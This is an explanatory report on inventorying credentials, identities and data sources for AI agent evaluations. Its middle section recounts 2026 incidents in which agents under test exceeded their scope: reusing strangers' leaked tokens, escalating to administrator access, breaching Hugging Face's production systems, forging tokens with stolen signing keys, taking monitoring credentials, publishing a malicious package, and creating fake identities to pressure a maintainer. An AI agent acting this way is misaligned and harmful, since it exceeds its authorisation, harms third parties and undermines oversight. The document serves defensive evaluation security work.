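# Inventories of credentials and data sources for AI agent evaluations: ownership, automatic expiry and data an agent must never reach

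## Identities, credentials and data sources in an agent run

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, read files and call online services over many steps towards a goal. Developers and outside testers evaluate what an agent can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. During an evaluation, the agent acts through accounts, keys and tokens that the testers supply, and it can read any data these give access to. It may also find access that nobody meant to give it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed evaluations in which models had acted outside the bounds of the test.

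An inventory is a maintained list of the identities, credentials and data sources that a test can use or reach. Security teams have long kept such lists for ordinary computer systems. Agent evaluations need them too, but differ from ordinary systems in ways that change what belongs on the list and how often someone has to check it.

### What happens in one run

A run is one attempt by one agent at one evaluation task, from start to shutdown. The harness is the software that starts the run, gives the agent its tools and records what the agent does. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, is a good example because the institute documents it in detail.

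The harness first creates a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the agent's commands will run. In Inspect this is typically a container, a walled-off group of processes with its own file system. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*, every test item gets its own sandbox so that one item's files cannot interfere with another's. The harness then copies in the files the task needs, which may come from the tester's disk or from a remote store such as a bucket, a named space for files at a cloud provider. If the task has a setup script, the harness runs it next.

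To start the agent, the harness sends the task description to the model through the model provider's API, the interface by which one program calls another. The model returns text and often a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to take an action such as running a shell command or editing a file. The harness carries out the request and sends the output back to the model, which generates its next reply. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. A grader then scores the result, for instance by running tests that the agent should not have seen, and the harness removes the sandbox.

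In Inspect, an agent's tools run in the harness, and only the work they send to the sandbox container runs there. Cutting the container's network connection therefore leaves the harness and the model provider connected. Web search still works, because the search never passes through the container. The UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Tools* also lists a code-execution tool that runs Python on the model provider's infrastructure, so an agent's code can run outside both the harness and the container.

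With Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, an add-on package, the harness runs on the tester's machine while each sandbox runs at a cloud company. Daytona, one of the two companies it supports, requires an account and an API key. Every Daytona run depends on that key, even though the agent has no use for it and no task description would mention it.

Inspect cleans up containers and networks when a task completes, but they can remain if cleanup is interrupted or if a tester turns it off to examine a failed run. Any password or token inside a remaining container stays there too.

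### Identities, credentials and what they open

An identity is the account or role under which a person or program acts. Microsoft describes a non-human identity as one that software uses to access systems and data automatically, much as a person would log in. A single run involves several identities. The harness has an account with the model provider, and each command in the sandbox runs as either an ordinary user or root, the administrator, who can read nearly every file there. Inspect also has a "local" setting that provides no sandbox, so commands run under the account of whoever started the evaluation and can reach that person's files.

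When a service requires no login, the caller still has an identity, "anonymous". *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists anonymous accounts as a type of account, alongside individual, shared, temporary and service accounts. It also includes them among the types that an organisation may want to prohibit because of the added risk.

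A credential is anything that proves an identity to a service. There are five main kinds:

- A password is a secret that a person or program presents together with an account name.
- An API key is a long random string that a service issues to a program, often so that it knows which customer to bill.
- A bearer token is a string that a service accepts from whoever presents it, with no further proof that the presenter is the rightful holder.
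- A certificate is a signed statement that ties a name to a public key, and its holder proves the name by using the matching private key.
- A signing key is the private key with which a service makes tokens that it will later accept, so anyone who obtains it can make tokens too.

Credentials differ greatly in how much access a thief would gain by stealing them. A stolen token gives the thief one identity, while a stolen signing key may give them any identity that the service recognises. Some credentials expire automatically, and others work until somebody disables them.

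Authentication establishes who is calling a service, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. NIST describes enforcing authorisation as controlling access between active subjects (users, or processes acting for them) and passive objects such as files and records. A service can authenticate a caller correctly and still authorise it wrongly. Suppose an agent has a valid token meant only for downloading software packages, and uses it to delete a package from the store. The service identified the agent correctly, but its authorisation was at fault because it allowed the deletion.

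A data source is any store or service a run can read from, such as a file system, database, bucket, log or website. An owner is the named person or team responsible for a credential or data source and able to revoke or close it. An owner needs both the responsibility and the access rights, because a listed contact without those rights can't shut off access in an emergency.

### A coding evaluation with 200 runs

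The same invented example is used throughout. A team wants to know how well an agent fixes faulty programs. It has written 40 tasks, and the agent attempts each one 5 times because its performance varies, for a total of 200 runs.

Each run uses four services. It calls the model through the provider's API and installs software libraries from an internal package mirror, the organisation's own copy of public packages. It also reads and answers bug reports on an issue tracker, where it has a test account, and fetches its task files from a bucket that anybody on the network can read.

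| What the run uses | Identity | Credential | Where the credential sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's API | The team's customer account | API key | Harness |
| Package mirror | A service account for evaluations | Bearer token, read only | Sandbox |
| Issue tracker | A test user | Password | Sandbox |
| Bucket of task files | Anonymous | None | Nowhere |

The team starts with the easiest setup, in which all 200 runs share each credential and nobody has recorded who owns it or when its access should end.

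The bucket is the item most likely to be left off the inventory. A search for passwords and keys will find the other three items but not the bucket, which has neither. An inventory therefore has to start from data sources as well as credentials.

Sharing credentials also makes it harder to trace an action to a particular run. If a strange comment appears on the issue tracker, the tracker's log will show the test user's name, which all 200 runs share. NIST asks organisations to consider this lack of accountability before they permit shared accounts. Giving every run its own set would solve the problem but would require 600 credentials instead of three, too many to manage by hand.

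The network may add a fifth line to the inventory. When a tester supplies no configuration, Inspect generates one that cuts the container off from the network. The agent in the example needs the mirror and the tracker, so the team has to write its own configuration. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a custom configuration completely replaces the generated one, and that the container software's default includes outbound internet access. The team may therefore have given the agent access to every public website as well as the two internal services. If so, the public internet is a data source for all 200 runs.

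### How evaluations differ from ordinary software

A conventional program calls the services its programmers wrote into it, so someone reading the code can list them, but an agent writes its commands during the run. The UK AI Security Institute says sandboxes are difficult to build partly because it is hard to predict which tools a model will need, how skilled it will be with them, and whether it will pursue misaligned goals. The inventory therefore has to cover everything a run could use, not just what the tester intends it to use.

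Repetition makes this worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that testers run cyber evaluations, which measure skill at attacking and defending computer systems, many thousands of times. Suppose an agent tries a stray credential in one run out of a thousand, and runs are independent. Over 200 runs, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. Over 5,000 runs, it is above 99 percent. Under these conditions, some agent will probably try a leftover key that an ordinary program would ignore for years.

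The model under test may also be less restrained than the one the public uses. Anthropic releases its models with classifiers, separate programs that check inputs and outputs and block prohibited cyber activity. Cyber evaluators work with those safeguards reduced, because a refusal gives little evidence of whether the model could do the task. The reason is sound, but reducing the safeguards weakens protection in the setting where the agent has the most reason to probe.

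Agents under test probe for ways around obstacles, and Anthropic says cyber evaluations create selection pressure towards persistence and creativity in doing so. Broken tasks add to this pressure, because agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline or a challenge has no solution. Anthropic therefore asks its evaluation partners to confirm beforehand that every challenge is solvable in principle. It also wants cyber evaluations to run by default with no outside connection except to the model's API, and with the API keys outside the sandbox.

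This may not apply as fully to coding evaluations, since repairing a program does not reward break-ins the way a hacking exercise does. Some evidence suggests that the difference is one of degree. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations of pre-release models, "cyber and otherwise". In the evaluations that used its sandbox tooling, it found no model that had broken the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

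### Where inventories come from

NIST divides this practice among several controls, its term for individual safeguards. CM-8 calls for an inventory that accurately reflects the system and lists every component exactly once. An optional addition to CM-8 also lists people, by name, position or role, whom the organisation can contact if a component is the source of a breach. Under CM-12, the organisation documents where given information is stored, which users have access to the components that hold it, and any change of location. AC-2 covers which types of account the organisation allows, who manages them, what each account may do and when to disable it.

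An evaluation team needs all of these together, but they leave some gaps. The components in CM-8 are hardware, software and firmware, so a bearer token is not listed as a separate item. NIST also leaves each organisation to set the interval between reviews. Version 5.2.0 of the catalogue still does not specify one. *Configuration Management*, from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces that version and gives a modification date of May 2026.

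The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, is more specific. It calls for an inventory of service accounts that lists at least each account's owning department, review date and purpose, and is reviewed at least quarterly. That interval suits a payroll system, but the 200 runs in the example could begin and end between two reviews, so a team that followed the quarterly minimum might never check the list during the runs.

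Guidance focused on software identities is more recent. OWASP, a community best known for its ranked lists of web application security risks, issued a Non-Human Identities Top 10 for 2025. Skverer (2025) explains in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* that many security teams had no standard view of the risks that service accounts and API keys pose. The contributors ranked the risks by how easy they are to exploit, how much damage they could cause, how common they are and how hard they are to detect. They drew on breach data, industry reports and their own experience. All of them came from security companies, so the ranking is best read as informed opinion from people with a commercial interest in the subject. The entries include long-lived secrets, overprivileged identities and poor isolation between environments (*OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, an unofficial Japanese translation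 that includes the English names).

Improper offboarding, the first item on the list, is the failure to remove an identity once its use is over. *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (2025), a revision of OWASP's text, distinguishes identities that nothing uses any more from identities whose owner has left, and adds the case of a departing employee who has seen a credential that still works. All three could happen in the example within months. The test user on the issue tracker becomes stale the day the last run ends. If the engineer who created the mirror token changes jobs, the token has no owner, and the engineer may still have a copy. OWASP recommends periodically confirming that each identity is still used, is still needed and has a valid owner, and decommissioning those that nobody needs.

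Cloud providers have begun to write such advice specifically for agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* warns against using shared or long-lived credentials in security tests, because they can end up in logs and reports. It also tells teams to specify before each assessment which tools and data stores are in scope and which are off limits.

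## Which credentials agents reached in the evaluation incidents of 2026

In the incidents of 2026, agents used far more credentials than their testers had given them. Some belonged to the testers' own organisation, and others to companies and individuals who had no part in the evaluation and did not know it was happening.

A run can gain access to a credential in five ways, which the coding evaluation with 200 runs can illustrate. The team supplies the mirror token when it sets up the sandbox. An agent finds a credential if it comes across an engineer's API key in an old log. A credential is issued on request if the mirror gives a token to any caller who asks. An agent creates a credential if it registers a second user on the issue tracker. If it then writes the new user's password in a bug report and an agent in a later run reads it, the later run has a credential left by an earlier one.

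The classification depends on how a run obtained the credential it used, so the same key can count as "found" in one run and "left over" in the next.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July

The largest incident began with a credential that OpenAI had issued deliberately. Its agents worked in sandboxes with restricted internet access and installed software from an internal package mirror that ran a product called Artifactory. Many jobs shared the same mirror credential by design, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

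In May, agents in training runs began using the mirror to exchange notes. On 12 May, an agent that could not reach a protein database file it needed wrote a message to the mirror asking other agents to upload the file. Over time, other agents found notes like this and added their own. They did not need to exploit a vulnerability, because the shared credential already let them write files. OpenAI's timeline calls it a "reader" credential, so an inventory that copied the label would have understated what the credential could do.

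Agents also began using strangers' credentials. Some users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had left their access tokens publicly visible. On 13 May, an agent looking for the missing file used one of them. On 26 May, agents found six and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and host a small program there. On 10 July, an agent found 14 in a public dataset and confirmed that they gave write access to the platform. OpenAI had not issued these tokens, so it could report them but not revoke them.

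On 26 June, agents in ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can attack flawed software, presented the shared credential to the mirror. The mirror issued an administrator token in return because of a flaw in its software, and agents used that token to create two administrator accounts. A monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity the next day. The on-call staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run did not have to stop.

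OpenAI found evidence of the administrator-level compromise on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the mirror unavailable. One of its teams had seen agents using the message board in late May, but in July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of this. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) discussed.

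OpenAI then revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared one from new jobs and rebuilt the mirror. These steps covered much of the guidance a good inventory would have contained for the shared credential. Within two days, agents had reached the internet again through another flaw and were leaving each other messages on the rebuilt mirror. Although OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new jobs, on 9 July the mirror issued access tokens valid for one year to callers who had not logged in. Attempts to use these tokens to gain administrator access failed, but the tokens would still have been valid for months after the runs that requested them ended.

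Between 10 and 13 July, agents used the exposed user tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to enter its production infrastructure. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test tasks. Inside, they found credentials for cloud accounts, production databases, code repositories, the company's private network and its internal messaging service, as well as dozens of API keys for other companies' services. They also obtained signing material, made a token with it and downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

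Some credentials gave agents very little access. A cloud provider typically gives temporary credentials to any program that requests them from inside a particular machine. One agent obtained a set of these from a Hugging Face production machine and could read that machine's own records, but Hugging Face's systems rejected its broader requests because the credentials had narrow permissions. Agents found more powerful credentials elsewhere.

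Agents used two other outside services. A public archive of pasted text contained the leaked credentials of a user at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". Agents found them there and used that person's account to store further credentials and files. They also took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company. The application did not require a login, so, like the anonymous bucket in the coding example, it would have been missing from even a complete list of credentials.

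Because the agents shared a message board, only one of them had to find a credential. One agent posted the 14 user tokens there for others to use, and another posted an API key for CyberGym, a security benchmark. Credentials from Hugging Face's production systems appeared on the board less than half an hour after the first successful disclosure. A separate run later used one of them to recover a pair of cloud storage credentials. An agent running a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used a production credential from the board to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset.

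On 13 July, agents obtained the signing key for the mirror's administrator tokens and used it to make a token, which the mirror accepted. Six days later, agents in a separate run, using another internal model, found the key in a part of the mirror's storage that could be read without logging in. The key was encrypted, but the earlier activity had also left the means of decrypting it there, along with code for making tokens. The later agents made a new administrator token. An inventory would class this storage as a data source readable without a login that contained a credential for controlling the whole mirror.

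On 19 July, agents also took tokens for OpenAI's build pipeline, which builds and tests software automatically, from a worker machine's disk. They then used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from a secret store, a service that keeps credentials and supplies them to authorised programs. The secrets included master keys for the mirror and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Less than three hours earlier, that tool had raised the alert that started the company's response.

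The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Such accounts are easy to miss during a clean-up, because an account with its own password can keep working after someone revokes the credential used to create it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, began a wider rotation as a precaution, and recommended that users replace their access tokens. When OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already rotated two of them. This helped the companies establish that they were probably investigating the same incident.

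### Anthropic's tests with an outside partner

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for cyber evaluations in which its model, Claude, had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation, according to Anthropic's post, as quoted by Willison (2026).

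All three incidents took place in environments belonging to Irregular, an outside company that runs evaluations for Anthropic. The prompts described the environments as simulations with no internet access. They were connected to the internet because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

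According to btw.media's summary of the post, Claude Opus 4.7 accessed credentials and production data in the four runs that affected one company. maxrave.dev's *Anthropic says Claude reached real systems during three cybersecurity evaluation incidents* describes the most serious case as access to a real company's database with several hundred rows of production data. The attacks relied on basic weaknesses and required no previously unknown flaw.

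Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before it was removed. Publishing on PyPI requires an account. The testers had no reason to supply a real one for a simulation, so the agent presumably registered an account or found someone else's. Either way, a list of supplied credentials would not have included that account.

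In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. In one of these runs, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to a real outside system, which brought the number of incidents to four. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further case of similar or greater severity.

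The same partner had built all four evaluations. An inventory based on the intended configuration would have repeated the original mistake by recording that these runs had no internet access. It also would not have helped in August, when Anthropic needed to know which runs had been online.

### Accounts created during the UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and no agent escaped the sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

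Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created several fake online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent could register as many identities as it wanted on a public service, so it did not need to take anyone else's.

One agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The messages explained how to reuse the accounts and files the agent had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Because shutting down a sandbox does not affect accounts on someone else's website, AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

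By allowing internet access, the institute in effect also let agents create identities. An inventory that listed the internet only as a place to download tools would have omitted this ability.

### Tokens for data behind a fee

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts a further set of cases into four categories. In one category, Claude got past a restriction to obtain data that required a token or a payment. Some of the cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, lists the reuse of access tokens among the behaviours.

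A case that became public later that month shows how little an agent may need to do to obtain a token. While Anthropic staff were using Claude for an internal statistics project, it requested a token for a dashboard of Georgia vote counts without anyone asking it to. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the information was normally available for a fee. *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Guardian report that an old version of the state agency's website issued such tokens to visitors.

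The data was not especially sensitive. An Anthropic spokesperson said the model had obtained only aggregate counts, which anyone can derive from voter data that the state sells (Wickert and Groves, *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data*, 2026). Georgia officials disputed that there had been a paywall to bypass, saying the information was available on the state's free public Data Hub (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data*, 2026).

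That disagreement affects how serious the case was, but not how the agent got the token, which the website issued on request. OpenAI's mirror issued its one-year tokens the same way. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) places the Georgia case alongside the October category of data behind a token or a fee. The case probably belongs in that category, but this is hard to confirm because Anthropic chose not to name organisations.

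### How much weight the accounts can bear

Nobody can estimate from these incidents how often agents misuse credentials. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included out-of-scope actions, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. The two rates aren't comparable because AISI gave its agents open internet access and counted any action beyond the scope of the test, whereas Anthropic was looking for agents that had compromised real systems from environments meant to be offline. The list of incidents described here is also incomplete, since Axios reports that Meta disclosed a similar case.

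Most of the evidence comes from cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards, and these conditions seem to affect agents' behavior a great deal. OpenAI found in later tests that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's production harness and instructions. Impossible tasks also contributed. The 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At AISI, a faulty prompt led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, although others went out of scope even with the instructions they needed.

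Evaluations outside cybersecurity are also at risk. OpenAI's agents first used a stranger's token while looking for a protein database file, and the Georgia token came from a statistics project. These are only two cases, and neither did much harm, but in both the agent was doing ordinary work with data.

The organisations involved wrote most of the accounts themselves, and they had reasons to leave things out. Some omissions protect third parties, such as the unnamed "Organization 1", and others may be harder to notice. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings. Some of the credentials in OpenAI's account of the intrusion were also ones that Hugging Face had already rotated, which gives that account some independent support.

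Outside reviews have concentrated on how the models behaved. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk, two METR staff members and a contractor for the research organisation Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI incident. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR has also agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI also planned a METR review of its own incident. On 23 October, Anthropic published its assessment of the Mythos 5 runs alongside an independent report.

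### Which credentials a list would have caught

The table groups the credentials by how they became available to the run that used them. It omits the PyPI account, whose origin is uncertain.

| How it came within reach | Credential | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied to the run | Shared credential for the package mirror | OpenAI, May to early July |
| Found | Hugging Face user tokens in public view: one, then six, then 14 | OpenAI, 13 May, 26 May and 10 July |
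| Found | A user's leaked credentials for "Organization 1" | OpenAI, 9 July |
| Found | Hugging Face production credentials and signing material | OpenAI, 11 to 13 July |
| Found | The mirror's signing key | OpenAI, 13 July |
| Found | Build-pipeline tokens, cloud credentials and 956 secrets | OpenAI, 19 July |
| Found | A company's credentials | Anthropic, reported 30 July |
| Issued on request | Administrator token for the mirror | OpenAI, 26 June |
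| Issued on request | One-year tokens for anonymous callers | OpenAI, 9 July |
| Issued on request | Temporary credentials of a Hugging Face machine | OpenAI, July |
| Issued on request | Token for the Georgia dashboard | Anthropic, internal use, reported 25 October |
| Created by the agent | Administrator accounts on the mirror, including 22 that responders removed | OpenAI, June and July |
| Created by the agent | Tokens made with stolen signing keys | OpenAI, 12, 13 and 19 July |
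| Created by the agent | Fake online identities | AISI, 25 to 28 July |
| Left by an earlier run | Hugging Face credentials and a CyberGym API key on the message board | OpenAI, July |
| Left by an earlier run | The mirror's signing key, in readable storage | OpenAI, 19 July |
| Left by an earlier run | Accounts with instructions for reuse | AISI, July |

A list of supplied credentials would have included only the shared credential in the first row. Listing it would still have been useful, because that credential made the first message board possible and agents exchanged it for an administrator token. A reviewer who saw one credential with write permission in use across many jobs would have had good reason to object before anything went wrong. But OpenAI's experience after 6 July suggests that fixing this one entry would not have been enough.

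The team would have had to list places as well as credentials to anticipate the other rows. Agents found credentials in public datasets, on a worker's disk and in a secret store. They got others from services that issued tokens freely or allowed open registration. Credentials could also pass between runs through any shared space where one run could write and another could read.

The coding evaluation has several such places, though its list contains only three credentials. All 200 runs can read and write on the issue tracker, so an agent could leave a password there for the next run. The mirror might issue tokens to anonymous callers, but the team has not checked. If the evaluation's custom network configuration allows outbound internet access, agents can also reach any token that a stranger has left in a public file.

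## Finding every identity and credential a run can use

The team wrote the coding evaluation's list of three credentials from what it already knew. To find the rest, it can read the files that describe a run, query the platforms that issue credentials, and look inside a sandbox before any agent has used it. The team should keep the three sets of results separate until all the searches are finished, because the overlap between them helps to estimate how many credentials all three searches missed.

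### Reading the files that describe a run

The harness configuration names the model provider and the environment variable or file that holds the API key. Deployment files set which account a container runs under, which secrets the platform inserts and which host directories the container can access. Tool definitions list the programs an agent can call, often with the keys those programs need.

The container image, a packaged file system from which each sandbox starts, takes more work to search because it consists of layers, each of which records changes to the layers beneath it. If an engineer copies in a key and deletes it later, the key can remain in an earlier layer. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns and Decker, 2023) examined 337,171 images from the public library Docker Hub and 8,076 private registries, and found secrets in 8.5 percent of the images, including 52,107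 private keys.

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88 percent required credentials and 53 percent relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. It also cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. An organisation's internal files may hold more or fewer secrets than these public ones, but the figures justify checking every MCP configuration file.

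Some widely used code checkers treat MCP configuration files as opaque data and find nothing in them. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that parses nine MCP configuration formats and flags sensitive environment variables, missing authentication and overly broad file access.

Credentials can also appear in ordinary prose. An agent skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill's written instructions may contain a credential, or its scripts may print one into the model's context, and that existing detectors do not cover these channels. In the coding evaluation, a task description might include the test user's password in a sentence about logging in to the issue tracker. Someone reading the 40 task descriptions would notice the password, but a search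 for "password=" would not find it.

The main weakness of this search is that files describe what somebody intended, which may differ from what the software does. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) screened 4,806 MCP servers and flagged 787 (16.4 percent) for using the file system although their category did not mention files. The screen is coarse, and many of these servers may have good reasons to save data, but a reviewer who relied on the categories would have missed all of them.

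### Asking the platforms

Platforms that issue credentials usually keep records of them that an administrator can export. The team needs a cloud provider's records of users, service accounts, keys, roles (identities that a person or program takes on temporarily) and grants (the permissions attached to each identity). A cluster, which is a group of machines that run containers together, has its own service accounts and grants. A code host can list access tokens, keys that open a single repository, connected applications and the secrets it holds for automated builds. The team in the example also needs records from the model provider, the package mirror and the issue tracker.

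These exports are the best source for permissions. For example, an export of grants should have shown that OpenAI's "reader" credential for the mirror could also write files. They can also show accounts that no file mentions. The 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's responders removed would not have been in any harness configuration, but a complete list of the mirror's users should have included them.

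An official export can omit the credentials that matter most to an evaluation team. The AWS credential report lists every user in an account, with the dates on which each password or key last changed and was last used, but it covers only the first two access keys per user and omits long-term API keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for calling AI models. A harness that uses Bedrock may depend on one of these keys. AWS directs customers to two other queries that return the missing items.

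The last-use dates help identify keys that nobody needs, but they can't show which run used a key. When someone uses an access key several times within 15 minutes, AWS records only the first use in this report, so dozens of runs that share a key could leave a single entry. AWS also generates a new report at most once every four hours, so a short evaluation could start and finish between reports.

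No platform can list the credentials that another company issued. The cloud provider's export will not include the model provider's API key, and neither company has a record of a token that a stranger left in a public dataset.

### Looking from inside an idle sandbox

For the third search, the harness starts a sandbox as it would for a run, but without an agent. Anything the team finds there would be available to an agent from the start of a run, regardless of what the files or platforms showed.

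The search has to run as the same user as the agent's commands, because another account would see different files. StepSecurity's *Credentials*, the documentation for a scanner that looks for credentials on developers' machines, describes this problem. The scanner runs under an administrator's account, so it has to look up file locations in the developer's settings. A developer can move a tool's credential file by setting an environment variable, and a scanner that checked only the default location would miss it.

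Inspecting one idle sandbox may not be enough. At OpenAI, network and tool access varied by dataset or workload. Some workloads were meant to have no internet access, and others limited browsing or package installation. In the coding evaluation, each of the 40 tasks has its own files and possibly its own setup script, so the team should inspect 40 idle sandboxes, one per task, but does not need to inspect 200.

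| Where to look | What may be there |
|---|---|
| Environment variables | Keys that the harness or platform passed in at the start |
| Home directories | Login files of command-line tools, private keys, package registry tokens |
| Mounted files | Cluster tokens, directories of the host machine, storage shared with other runs |
| Process data | Passwords in the start-up commands or environments of other programs |
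| Cloud metadata addresses | Temporary credentials for the machine on which the sandbox runs |
| Version history | Keys that somebody deleted from the current files but not from earlier versions |
| Agent and tool configuration | Keys for MCP servers, skills with credentials in their instructions |

Programs inside a cloud machine can request the machine's temporary credentials from a network address called the cloud metadata address, as one of OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Searching the sandbox's files would not reveal these credentials, so the team has to check whether the address responds.

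Home directories are easier to search because tools keep their credentials in predictable places. StepSecurity's scanner checks 13 sources, including AWS, SSH, Docker, npm and the GitHub command-line tool, and the company says malicious packages search the same short list. If the scanner can't read a file, it records the result as incomplete. An evaluation team should do the same, because an unreadable file may still contain a credential.

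A run can have credentials that nobody requested. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on clusters, groups containers into units called pods. If a deployment file names no service account for a pod, Kubernetes assigns one, according to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*. By default, it also places a credential for that account inside the pod, where a program can use it to call the cluster's control interface. The team can turn this off, but it may not know the credential is there, because the deployment file doesn't mention it. The credential can be found among the mounted files inside the sandbox.

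### Listing "anonymous" as an identity

The team can find services that work without a credential, like the bucket of task files, by sending a harmless request with no login to each service the idle sandbox can connect to. If a service returns data or performs the request, the inventory needs an entry for it with "anonymous" as the identity.

The Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-4633* explains that a request that no authentication method has rejected receives the username "system:anonymous" by default. The request is also placed in a group for unauthenticated callers, and an administrator can give permissions to that username or group like any other. The proposal would let administrators restrict anonymous requests to chosen endpoints.

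In the coding evaluation, the team should test the mirror and the issue tracker this way. It should also check whether either service gives anonymous callers a token or an account. It is safest to check this in the service's settings, because a successful request would create another credential to clean up.

### How secret scanners work

A container image has too many files for anyone to read, so teams use secret scanners, which search text for strings that look like credentials. Scanners use fixed patterns, entropy or live validation, and many combine these methods.

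A fixed pattern describes the format of one type of credential. Keys for the payment company Stripe, for example, begin with "sk" or "pk", then "live" or "test", followed by letters and digits. Patterns are precise when the issuer uses a distinctive format, but they miss any type of credential that nobody has written a pattern for. They can also match placeholders, such as a Stripe prefix followed by a row of ones.

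Entropy measures how unpredictable the characters in a string are. Scanners use it to find random-looking keys with no known format. The formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string made up by character i. The word "password" has eight characters. Six letters appear once, each with a share of 1/8, and "s" appears twice, with a share of 1/4. The six single letters contribute 6 × 1/8 × 3 = 2.25 bits and the "s" contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, so H = 2.75 bits per character.

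Eight characters can score at most 3 bits, so even a random eight-character password would score only slightly more than the word "password". A scanner with a threshold of 4 would miss both. If the test user's password on the issue tracker is short, an entropy search will probably not find it.

Longer strings are also hard to classify by entropy. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compares a 47-character string that resembles a key with the harmless "ThisIsAReallyLongString". It reports scores of 4.08 for the key-like string and 4.11 for the harmless one. Applying the formula to the strings as printed gives 4.12 and 4.09, so the paper seems to have swapped the two scores. Either way, the scores are too close for any threshold to be of much use in separating such strings.

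With live validation, the scanner tries a suspected credential on the service that issued it. TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, tests an AWS key by looking up which AWS identity it belongs to. Basak and colleagues found that validation raised the share of TruffleHog's alerts that were correct from 6 percent to 90 percent and reduced the number of alerts from more than 90,000 to 611. However, TruffleHog does not report an active key if it can't connect to the service, so a scanner inside a sandbox with no outside connection could fail to report working keys.

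Validating a credential also means using it, so the attempt appears in the service's logs and may set off an alarm. If the key belongs to someone outside the team's organisation, the team has used it without permission, as one of OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face users' tokens. It is safer to validate only the organisation's own credentials and to report the others to their issuers without trying them.

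### How accurate scanners are

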